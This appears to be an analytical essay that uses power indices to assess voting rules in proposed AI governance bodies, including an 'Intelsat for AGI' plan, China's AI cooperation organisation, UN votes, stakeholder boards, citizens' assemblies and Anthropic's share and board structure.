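The United States is pivotal if it joins sixth or later, which is four of the nine positions, so its Shapley-Shubik index is 4/9. The Banzhaf and Coleman figures suit safety decisions better, and they show that the allies have real power, because any four of them can block a major decision even if together they hold only a few percent of the equity.

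The two versions still contrast after countries have bought all the shares. The next table assumes that the eight smaller founders split their 15 points equally, that countries in good standing can vote and all vote together, and that a single country, such as China, buys all 23 points for sale.

| Party | Votes | Banzhaf index under the draft treaty | Banzhaf index with the founders' condition |
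|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 52% | 21% |
| Each other founder | 1.9% | 1.6% | 8% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Buyer of the remaining shares | 23% | 21% | 7% |

Under the draft treaty, each party's power is roughly proportional to its share of the votes. The founders' condition multiplies each small founder's power index by about five and lowers everyone else's. The buyer, with 23% of the votes, has slightly less power than New Zealand would have with 1.9%.

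This is awkward for a plan meant to attract China. If China bought every available share and won over every country in good standing, they would together have 33 points, just short of the third needed to block a decision, so they would still need a founder's support. China would still gain profits and the right to buy advanced chips by joining, but its votes would give it little reason to invest.

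In both versions, the United States has a veto, because the other members together hold at most 48% of the votes. The veto also covers enforcement, so the other members could not vote to punish the United States for breaking the treaty. The plan's other safeguards, kill switches and divided model weights, are meant for that situation.

### Who gets a seat

The project's board of governors would include every country that has made more than 1% of the investment. Forethought does not say how the eight smaller founders would split their 15% of the equity. An equal split would give each of them about 1.9% and a seat. If they split it in proportion to GDP, a founder would need more than a fifteenth of the eight countries' combined GDP to get a seat.

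On rounded figures for 2025, the eight economies have a combined GDP of about $21 trillion, which puts the threshold for a seat at about $1.4 trillion. New Zealand, with a GDP of about $0.26 trillion, would get 0.2% of the equity and no seat. The Netherlands, with about $1.3 trillion, would get about 0.95%, so whether it has a seat depends on how the project counts investment. If the total excludes the 10% reserved for countries in good standing, because that share is a gift, the Dutch share rises to about 1.06%, just above the threshold. The Netherlands is a founder because the chip industry depends on it, and a rule based on GDP doesn't account for that.

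The plan also doesn't specify whether a founder without a seat counts towards the six that must agree. If New Zealand counts as one of the nine but has no way to agree, the United States would need the agreement of five of the other seven. Three founders, rather than four, could then block a major decision, and the share of combinations that pass would fall from 18% to 11%.

The draft also invites the EU to buy shares, although two of its member states, Germany and the Netherlands, are already founders. If the EU can vote, those two countries would influence its votes as well as casting their own. A treaty could address this by treating the EU and its member states as parties under common control.

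### Changing the thresholds

One way to limit American control is to raise the threshold for ordinary decisions. If the threshold were 60% and every share had been sold to countries, the United States would need eight more percentage points to pass a decision. Any five of the smaller founders, the countries in good standing, or the buyer of the remaining shares could supply them. The American Banzhaf index would fall from 100% to 59%. But the change would make no difference while only the founders can vote, because the United States then has 77.6% of the votes.

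The original Intelsat avoided this problem by requiring the American votes plus another 12.5%. If the nine founders used that rule and the other eight held equal shares, a decision would need the United States and five others, as it does under the founders' condition. The rule would also keep working if companies bought most of the shares, because a higher American percentage would not reduce the number of votes needed from others.

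For major decisions, raising the vote threshold and raising the number of founders help different parties. If the vote threshold rises from two-thirds to 80%, with all the shares sold as in the earlier table and the founders' condition in place, the country with 23% of the votes gains a veto. Its Banzhaf index rises from 7% to 20%, as high as that of the United States. Each smaller founder's index drops from 8.1% to 7.5%, and the countries in good standing become powerless. If China had bought the shares, raising this threshold to protect America's allies would mostly benefit China.

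Changing the number of founders affects the allies more directly. Under the table's assumption that the United States already has enough votes by itself, only the number of founders matters.

| Founders needed | US Banzhaf measure | Each other founder's measure | Each other founder's power to block | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 64% | 14% | 21% | 32% |
| 6 of 9 | 36% | 14% | 38% | 18% |
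| 7 of 9 | 14% | 8% | 57% | 7% |

Lowering the requirement from six founders to five would benefit the United States without reducing the other founders' Banzhaf measure. The other founders would lose some power to block decisions but gain some power to pass them. Raising the requirement to seven would strengthen each ally's veto threat but reduce its overall influence, because so few proposals would pass. Each ally's share on the rescaled Banzhaf index would misleadingly rise from 9.4% to 10.2%.

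The plan applies the same voting rule to irreversible steps and to enforcement, although the best number of founders to require depends on the decision. Requiring seven would be sensible for an irreversible step such as releasing model weights. But the same requirement would let three reluctant founders block enforcement of the treaty against a country that trains a forbidden model.

### The case for an American majority

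Forethought gives the United States 52% mainly to make the agreement feasible. The country dominates AI, and the most likely alternative to an international project is one that the US government or US companies control outright. An agreement that gives allies a veto over a few decisions would therefore be an improvement, even if they have no say over the rest. Allies would join because otherwise they would have almost no control over AGI.

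The United States would also benefit, because other countries would share the costs, let their researchers take part and give the project priority access to chips. Those countries could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or sell it to China. Forethought argues that such threats need not be very convincing, because the plan asks the United States to give up little.

The original Intelsat is some evidence for this reasoning. According to Forethought, the United States could have built a satellite system alone, but chose a shared one without much pressure from its allies. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and other countries would have had to build or permit ground stations anyway. Weighted votes let it keep primary control while giving its allies some influence.

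But the same history can support offering Washington less. Forethought notes that the United States depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites, when Europe considered a rival system and found that it lacked the technology. Countries that control essential steps in making chips have a stronger position, particularly if they negotiate together, as the plan recommends. They might get more than 15% of the equity, or a say over training runs.

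The strongest objection to the American majority is that it conflicts with the plan's own aim of keeping superintelligence out of any one country's control. The United States would be a dictator over ordinary decisions, with control of the budget, the staff and possibly the pace of training. The founders' condition limits what the United States can do with a finished model, but it does less to stop the country from learning how to build one and then leaving.

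Another problem is that the proposal excludes most of the world. Forethought concedes that its proposed group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but defends it as possibly the only way to get meaningful international control. In a separate survey of international bodies, Forethought found that weighted voting makes it easier to recruit powerful states, but increases the risk that they will exploit weaker ones and tends to reduce compliance. Lower compliance would be serious for this project, which needs countries with little voting power to give up training their own frontier models.

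The survey nevertheless suggests that rich allies might accept unequal votes. Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where they have about 3% and 1% of the votes. Forethought warns that countries may accept unequal votes only in lending institutions, or only where members contribute a lot of money. An AI project would probably involve large contributions, but being outvoted could have much worse consequences than a bad loan.

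The plan would be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreements. Members would have to replace it within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. When Intelsat's members renegotiated, the United States accepted a smaller share of the votes, as it had expected to. The countries in an AGI project would negotiate after the technology existed, with half the computing power in the United States. The draft has no rule for what happens if they fail to agree. If the interim rules continue, the United States could keep its majority by refusing every alternative.

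### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's World AI Cooperation Organization does not weight its members' votes. According to Magliveras (2026), Article 7 of its founding agreement requires the Council of members to try to reach consensus first. If it can't, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided that at least two-thirds of all members attend.

Membership has grown since 29 countries signed the agreement in July 2026. China's foreign ministry said in November that 38 countries had become founding members and that China was the first to ratify, Xinhua reported (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). A country with a few million people would have the same formal voting power as China, 1/38 or 2.6% on either standard index.

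If all 38 members vote, a proposal needs 26 votes. A member is pivotal when exactly 25 of the other 37 vote yes, so its Banzhaf measure is 1.3%, compared with 12.9% under simple majority rule. Only 1.7% of possible vote combinations would pass a proposal, so the rule strongly favours inaction when opinion is divided. These figures treat each vote as a coin toss, which probably exaggerates the difficulty of passing a proposal, because countries that choose to join a Chinese-led organisation are likely to agree more often than chance.

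A proposal needs fewer votes to pass when attendance is low. The Council can meet with 26 members present, and 18 votes, fewer than half of the full membership, are then enough to pass a proposal. Thirteen members can block a proposal by voting no when everyone attends, or by staying away so that the Council can't make decisions.

This could make regional blocs powerful. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, including 16 from Asia and 13 from Africa. The African members could block any proposal by voting together, while China would need at least 12 partners to block one. On the formal rules alone, China has less control over its own organisation than the United States would have over Intelsat for AGI.

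The organisation's early life could be different, because the agreement takes effect once three countries ratify it. Magliveras warns that two members could then hold a meeting. Both would have to vote yes to reach two-thirds unless one abstained, although he says one vote could carry a decision. With 29 members and the minimum 20 present and voting, a decision takes 14 votes, not the 13 he gives. His concern is still reasonable, because if only a few countries have ratified when the Council adopts its rules of procedure, China and one or two partners could settle matters that bind everyone who joins later.

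Those rules could matter more than the votes, because the agreement provides for an elected chair but doesn't set out the chair's powers. The Council's main staff will work in Shanghai. Members will pay according to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, but larger payments won't bring extra votes. The organisation may also take money from companies and non-members if the Council approves. A country that proposes most of the projects and pays for them can have considerable influence even with one vote in 38. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will shape the organisation's standards or adopt Chinese ones.

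The votes also cover modest subjects so far. According to Magliveras, the organisation will deal only with civilian AI, and its tasks include training, technical cooperation and aligning national rules. Its founding agreement, as he describes it, does not give the Council a vote on whether a member's company may train or release a frontier model, and the United States is not a member.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) proposes an international AI organisation with binding safety standards and a plenary in which all states are equal. Separate bodies, each with its own voting rules, would manage shared computing power and test frontier models. The article specifies no voting thresholds, so nobody can yet calculate who would control these bodies.

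### Votes on AI at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly also gives each country one vote. In February 2026 it approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI by an overwhelming majority, despite strong objections from the United States (LexisNexis, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The United States could have vetoed such a resolution in the Security Council.

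In a closer vote in November, one of the Assembly's main committees approved a Russian resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). Excluding abstentions, 58% voted yes. The resolution would have failed under the World AI Cooperation Organization's two-thirds rule, which would have required 91 of the 136 votes cast. It would also have failed if it had needed a majority of all 193 UN members, which is 97 votes.

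How much power abstainers have depends on the voting rule. When a body counts only yes and no votes, an abstention helps whichever side is ahead. When it requires a fixed number of yes votes, an abstention has the same effect as a no. Standard power indices leave out abstentions, so they don't measure this difference.

Equal votes give countries that develop little AI a large majority. Mills cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states were absent from seven prominent AI governance initiatives. Those 118 could pass a resolution by simple majority even if every other country opposed it, but they would be 11 votes short of a two-thirds majority. Brookings cites the scientific panel's estimate that the United States and China, which together have two of the Assembly's 193 votes, have about 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

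UN General Assembly votes have had little direct effect on AI developers. Magliveras argues that the UN's current AI initiatives can't produce binding law. A country can have the power to change the result of an Assembly vote, but the result may not change what any company does. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states discuss the subject, first met in July 2026 and will meet again in May 2027. Because it is a forum for discussion, voting power is a poor measure of who influences it.

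The scientific panel may have more influence through its reports. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence. Its choice of topics and sources could still influence governments, so the Assembly's vote to approve the panel's members may matter more than a vote on a resolution.

### Borrowed rules and treaties to halt development

Other advocates want institutions modelled on existing ones. Mills reports that a September 2026 declaration by 22 countries called for mandatory testing of frontier systems and raised the possibility of a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United States, China and Britain did not sign. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is another common model.

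According to Forethought's survey of international bodies, CERN and the IAEA normally give members equal votes and decide by majority. The IAEA requires a two-thirds majority for some matters, including its budget, and NATO requires unanimity. The next table applies similar rules to the nine founders of Intelsat for AGI, to show what the United States gains from holding a majority of the votes.

| Rule for nine founders | US Banzhaf measure | Each other founder's measure | Combinations that pass |
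|---|---|---|---|
| Any five | 27% | 27% | 50% |
| Any six | 22% | 22% | 25% |
| Any six, including the United States | 36% | 14% | 18% |
| All nine | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The third row shows the rule for major decisions in Intelsat for AGI while only the founders vote. It differs from the second row only in giving the United States a veto, which raises American influence by about two-thirds and lowers each ally's by more than a third. If the negotiators agreed on an ordinary two-thirds vote among equals for major decisions, the United States could keep its majority of the equity and profits without that veto.

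A treaty to stop the development of superintelligence would need different rules from a project to build it. Scher and colleagues, who drafted such a treaty, want few parties to have a say over changes to it. The effect of giving a few parties vetoes depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose the United States and China each have a veto over decisions about a halt. If the halt continues until both vote to end it, either country can keep it in force. But if it expires every two years unless both vote to renew it, either can end it by voting no, and a country that secretly expects to win a race to superintelligence has good reason to do so.

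The same choice arises for the treaty's technical limits. As algorithms improve, developers can build a more capable model with the same amount of computing power, so a fixed limit on computing power becomes less strict over time. If lowering the limit takes a joint vote, one country can veto the change, and the restriction keeps weakening even though no one voted to relax it. The drafters could avoid this by having the limit fall automatically unless the parties agree to hold it steady. Each country would have the same voting power, but a veto would now keep the limit falling.

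## Boards that seat companies, experts and the public

Some proposals for governing AI give votes to companies, researchers, campaign groups or ordinary citizens as well as to states. Supporters argue that governments don't build the most capable systems and don't speak for everyone those systems affect. The proposals usually describe who gets a seat in more detail than how the votes work. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared what five large AI developers want from public governance and found a variety of proposals without clear rules.

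### Equal seats for four groups

Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* has the broadest membership, with equal representation for states, industry, researchers and civil society (charities, campaign groups and similar organisations). The organisation would license the interfaces through which outside software uses powerful models, and could revoke the access keys of anyone who broke its rules. States could veto foundational standards but not technical enforcement. Bayer suggests rotating seats and open nominations for working groups, but does not give the number of seats, the threshold for decisions or a method for choosing each group's representatives.

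It is also unclear whether each state would have a veto or only the states as a group. Suppose each of the four groups has five seats and a decision needs 11 of the 20 votes. If at least three of the five states must also agree, 29% of possible vote combinations pass. If all five must agree, only 2.7% do.

Even without a veto, equal seats would not guarantee equal influence. Researchers might often side with industry, because many AI experts work for the companies or depend on them for funding or access to models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) warns that the expertise needed to test frontier models is increasingly concentrated in the private sector. The table shows what happens on the 20-seat board if some members form a bloc and the rest vote independently.

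| Members who always vote together | Share of seats | Bloc's Banzhaf measure | Each other member's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 17.6% |
| Five from industry | 25% | 79% | 9.2% |
| Five from industry and two researchers | 35% | 94% | 3.5% |
| Five from industry and all five researchers | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Industry would decide almost every vote with the support of only two of the five researchers. These figures exaggerate its power if the other members also form blocs. If states and civil society each vote as one, an alliance of industry and researchers has ten votes and needs the support of either group to pass anything. Although the alliance has half the seats, its Banzhaf index is then 60%, and states and civil society have indices of 20% each.

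### Separate chambers at the Global Fund

A board can prevent such an alliance from outvoting everyone else by requiring support from every group. If decisions on the 20-seat board needed three of the five votes in each group, industry and researchers could pass nothing without the other two groups. But any three companies could block a safety standard, and only 6% of possible vote combinations would pass a proposal, compared with 41% under a simple majority.

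The Global Fund, which finances programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, uses two such chambers. Ten of its board's 20 voting members represent donors, and ten represent implementers, the countries and organisations that carry out the programmes. Companies, private foundations, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and people affected by the diseases all have voting seats. The DCNGO Delegation's *The Global Fund Board* explains that this design gives donors and implementers equal standing.

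The Global Fund says its bylaws require the board's final vote on appointing an executive director to win two-thirds of each group. Each group has ten members, so a candidate needs seven votes from each. The next table compares this rule with a single vote that needs 14 of the 20 members.

| | Any 14 of 20 | Seven of ten in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's Banzhaf measure | 5.2% | 2.8% |
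| Combinations that pass | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| Each member's power to block | 45% | 48% |
| Each member's power to initiate | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Fewest members who can block | Seven | Four from the same group |

A member is pivotal under the two-chamber rule when exactly six of the other nine in its group vote yes and at least seven members of the other group do too. The first condition has a probability of 16.4% and the second 17.2%, so each member has a 2.8% chance of being pivotal. The rescaled Banzhaf index and the Shapley-Shubik index do not show this change, since they give every member 5% under both rules.

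Dividing a board into chambers reduces each member's overall influence, mainly the power to get proposals passed, and makes it easier for a small group to block a decision. For example, a proposal backed by all ten donors and six implementers fails, even though 16 of the 20 members support it.

Three of the ten implementer seats belong to civil society, with one each for NGOs from developed countries, NGOs from developing countries, and affected communities. These three members can block a proposal only if at least one other implementer joins them, because the votes of the other seven are enough to pass it. How much protection this gives civil society depends on how often those seven disagree. If the board counted only votes cast and two of the seven abstained, a proposal would need six of the remaining eight votes, and the three civil-society members could block it by themselves.

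A single seat can also represent many parties. According to the EECA Constituency, which represents Eastern Europe and Central Asia, each of its member countries can send one delegate from government and one from civil society. The delegates decide by consensus or, failing that, by simple majority. In a constituency of ten countries where each delegate has a vote, a delegate would decide the constituency's position 17.6% of the time, and that position would decide the board's vote 2.8% of the time, so the delegate would decide the board's vote about 0.5% of the time. But civil society would have half the delegates behind that seat, and a count of the board's civil-society seats would not include them.

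The board decides some matters without a vote. According to a guide by GFAN (2025), a network of health advocates, delegations try to reach consensus, or something close to it, on all key decisions. They redraft proposals after discussion and sometimes still need a vote. The threshold can influence these negotiations even when nobody votes, because four determined members of one group know they can hold out for changes.

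### An industry-funded regulator

The most prominent model in the United States is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the brokerage industry and supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body to vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but companies would later have to take part to release a model in the United States.

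Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a FINRA-style plan of its own. According to 杨's summary of the report in *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, the body would answer to the SEC, and technology and financial companies would help set its standards. Hassabis wanted a panel of independent technical experts to review the models, with industry supplying money and computing power. Bloomberg's sources did not make clear which tests the government's version would use, how it would be funded or what role the SEC would play.

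AI companies had their own reasons to want a new regulator. In June, US export controls had forced Anthropic to take two models offline temporarily, and OpenAI had made major changes to a model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had gone too far.

By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the three companies had also chosen FINRA as their model. Without government oversight, the body would lack one of FINRA's main safeguards.

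FINRA's other main safeguard is that public governors must outnumber industry representatives on its board, but this may protect less than it seems to. Suppose an AI regulator has six public governors and five from industry, and decides by simple majority. If the industry governors vote as a bloc, they need only one public governor to agree with them. The bloc then has a Banzhaf measure of 97%, compared with 3% for each public governor.

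The Council on Foreign Relations describes a concern about "composition drift", in which public representatives develop conflicts of interest that shift the board's priorities. On this 11-member board, drift by one public governor would make the industry bloc a dictator. Extra public seats would protect mainly against drift. With eight public governors and five from industry, the bloc's Banzhaf measure would still be 93%, but it would need two public governors on its side to control every vote.

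### Who appoints, pays and dismisses

The public governors could also be too united. If one official can dismiss any of them at will, all six may vote as that official wants, which would give the official control of a majority of the board without a seat on it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator controlled by the White House. But someone still has to appoint the members of an independent board, just as someone has to appoint the members of the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

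Dividing appointments among several bodies makes it harder for one of them to control a majority. Fixed terms also help if nobody can end them early without a stated cause. An older version of the Global Fund's *Operating Procedures of the Board and Committees* sets two-year terms for board members. Short terms, and the rotating seats that Bayer suggests, limit how long a captured member can do damage. But they could also make members who hope to work in the industry afterwards more dependent on it.

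Funding can compromise even a well-chosen board. The Council on Foreign Relations compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that paid credit-rating agencies for their ratings, which undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that only neutral, non-industry money pay for defining what counts as "safe" and "tested", though AI companies could still pay for shared testing equipment. This would help, but companies could keep some influence by controlling access to their models. Evaluators now get access at the company's discretion, one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. If a board can vote against a release but can't demand access to the model, it has little information on which to base its vote.

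Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, emphasise constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Such constraints would leave less to a board's judgement, because an auditor could check whether a company had met a defined requirement. Someone would still have to set the requirement and choose the auditor. If the company chose the auditor, it could replace one whose findings it disliked.

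### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, to hear evidence and deliberate. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

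Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Everyone would rather share the stag, but any hunter who doubts the others will chase a hare instead. They think companies and governments would similarly prefer a joint slowdown to a race, if each could trust the others to keep to it. Such trust requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators engaged by a company and using its own risk thresholds cannot reassure its rivals.

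An assembly might be more credible, but its members would still rely on technical evaluators to tell them whether a company had kept its promise. The argument also depends on every side preferring a shared slowdown to victory. A government that expected to win the race and considered victory worth the danger would have a reason to continue even if it trusted its rivals to stop.

In August 2026, Landemore set out a three-stage plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI models would first consult people around the world online, and people would then deliberate with each other online. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a global assembly, with the UN as the natural convener. The plan does not specify the global assembly's size or voting threshold.

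An assembly's size matters because chance affects who gets selected. Suppose 30% of the population opposes a policy that needs a two-thirds majority in the assembly. Opponents would have enough seats to block the policy in about 22% of randomly chosen assemblies of 100 people, but in only about 1% of assemblies of 1,000. These figures assume that everyone is equally likely to take part and that nobody changes their mind during the discussion.

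The online consultation has a different weakness, because it would probably run on the platforms of a few AI companies, whose models would summarise what people said. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared. A biased summary could influence the result before anyone voted. She proposes that people check and amend the text in the later stages.

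The global assembly's conclusions would not be legally binding. Landemore expects them to gain authority gradually as governments and campaigners cite them, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. The assembly would have no voting power over any decision to release a model, although it could influence what the voters considered acceptable. A treaty could give it formal power by making it a separate chamber whose consent would be required for decisions such as ending a pause.

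*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* describes assemblies as exceptionally well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it should accept. They work slowly, which helps with such questions but would be a serious drawback in an emergency. An assembly could set the acceptable risk of a major accident in advance and leave engineers to decide whether a particular model exceeds it.

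### The case for stakeholder seats

Companies know their systems better than governments do, so rules written without them may be unworkable. Companies may also be more willing to follow rules they helped write. Bayer's licensing scheme would depend on this cooperation, because a developer could avoid it by using unregistered interfaces or running a model privately. These are good reasons to consult companies, but weaker reasons to give them votes. The World Health Organization and the World Bank have non-voting seats on the Global Fund's board, and AI companies could advise a regulator in the same way. Giving companies votes is easier to justify if they would otherwise refuse to join, or if the body cannot legally make them comply.

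The main danger is capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to regulate it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Separate chambers for companies, experts and the public can stop industry from imposing its preferences, but they also let industry block new restrictions. This veto is most dangerous when a model stays in use unless every chamber agrees to stop it.

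Seats for civil society and citizens address a different problem. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a handful of executives and officials are making decisions about AI without political accountability. She cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. The poll shows a gap between public opinion and current policy, but it does not show that the public wants campaign groups or randomly chosen citizens to decide.

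Civil-society representatives usually have no mandate from voters, and their organisations may disagree about whom they represent. People chosen by lot have no mandate from voters either, but they can resemble the population more closely than professional advocates do. Elected governments have a stronger claim to speak for their own citizens, but not for people abroad who bear the same risks. Requiring a citizens' chamber to consent to irreversible steps, such as releasing model weights, would give those people some protection without letting the chamber approve a release alone.

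## Shares, trusts and boards at AI companies

Until a treaty or joint regulator takes over, AI companies decide for themselves whether to release a frontier model, so power over releases lies with whoever can appoint and dismiss their directors. In most companies, shareholders choose the directors, with votes in proportion to the money they have invested. At the leading AI companies, a few founders or trustees often choose them, whatever their financial stake. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has one of the most elaborate arrangements and had to publish the rules for it when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026.

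### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a kind of Delaware company whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" and describes five classes of shares.

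| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
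| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The Class F share always carries 50.1% of this vote, however many new shares Anthropic sells. So when the founders' company takes a position, it is a dictator in the general vote and the Class A holders are powerless. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

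The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That would reduce their stake to about 2%, but their Class F share would still have 50.1% of the vote.

A smaller percentage would have served the founders almost as well. With 40% of the general vote, they would lose only if more than five-sixths of the Class A votes went against them, which is unlikely when many thousands of investors vote. The other ten percentage points protect them against near-unanimous opposition. Because of those points, investors also know in advance that a campaign against the founders can't succeed while the founders agree with each other.

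Amazon and Google have large investments in Anthropic but no general votes. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock after the listing and Google owned 13.4%, all of it Class N. Shares that either company sells to an unaffiliated buyer generally convert to Class A and gain votes, but the Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the vote.

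Suppliers may instead have influence through contracts. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of cash for chip rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets. Zinner points out that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Voting indices would give these companies a score of zero whether or not they used these rights.

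### When the founders disagree

The founders' company has seven members: Dario Amodei (chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the Class F share. If they can't form a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). For example, if Class A holders voted 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal, the Class F votes would split the same way and the proposal would pass.

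Seven founders can't tie if they all vote yes or no, but six can. The next table counts the Class A holders as one voter who takes the position of their majority.

| Founders remaining | Can they tie? | Each founder's Banzhaf measure | Class A's Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | No | 31% | 0% |
| 6 | Yes | 31% | 31% |
| 5 | No | 37.5% | 0% |
| 4 | Yes | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | No | 50% | 0% |
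| Fewer than 3 | Class F lapses after 90 days | – | 100% |

With six founders, four can win without the public and three can win with it. The public counts as much as a seventh founder would and is pivotal in the 20 of 64 combinations in which the founders split three to three. If a second founder leaves, the public loses this power again. The influence of these outside investors therefore depends arbitrarily on whether the number of founders is odd or even.

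Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the voting group leaves out Mann, whom the company still considers a co-founder. With Mann as an eighth member, the group could have tied from the start, and the public would have had a Banzhaf measure of 27%.

Abstentions can also leave the decision to the public. If four of the seven founders must agree and one abstains, the other six can split evenly, which again gives the public a measure of 31%. If two abstain, a three-to-two vote falls short of four, and the public decides in 20 of the 32 possible combinations, or 62.5%.

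These percentages probably exaggerate the chance of a deadlock, since people who have run a company together for years don't vote independently and at random. A deadlock also wouldn't leave the decision entirely to outsiders, because the founders' own Class A shares would count in the Class A vote unless the rules exclude them. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies.

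Once the Class F share lapses, Class A holders will decide the general vote themselves, but they won't be able to replace the board quickly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the directors will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Even an investor who bought most of the Class A shares could fill only the seats that the trust doesn't control.

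### The trust's majority on the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. If the trust's four directors vote together, they decide everything that needs a simple majority of the board.

The trust's four directors may not vote together, since the trust chooses them but doesn't cast their votes. If they vote independently while the three founder-elected directors form a bloc, the result is the same as in the earlier example of a seven-member board with a bloc of three: the bloc has a Banzhaf measure of 87.5% and each trust director has 12.5%. Before the listing, the trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. They had less history together than the Amodeis did, so the founders'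 side may find it easier to stay united.

The trust also lost its majority because of a single empty seat. Business ethics professor Ewan Kingston dates that majority to 14 April 2026, when Narasimhan joined the board. The trust then had four directors, and the other three were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors with preferred shares had elected. Trust director Jay Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by a writer using the name loops. His departure left three directors on each side.

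The chief executive broke ties, so on a six-person board he effectively had two votes and the other five directors had one each. A proposal needed four of the seven votes. He was pivotal whenever two or three of the other five voted yes, which happens in 20 of the 32 ways they can vote.

| | All seven seats filled | One trust seat empty |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's Banzhaf measure | 31% | 62.5% |
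| Chief executive's Banzhaf index | 14% | 33% |
| Each other director's Banzhaf measure | 31% | 25% |
| Each other director's Banzhaf index | 14% | 13% |
| Trust directors' Banzhaf measure if they vote as a bloc | 100% | 75% |

The last row assumes that everyone outside the trust's bloc votes independently. With the seat empty, the trust's three directors needed one ally and lost if the other three united against them. If the Amodeis also voted as a pair, they had three of the seven votes, the same as the trust's directors, and Razavi had one. Any two of these three parties could then win together, so Razavi had as much influence as either bloc.

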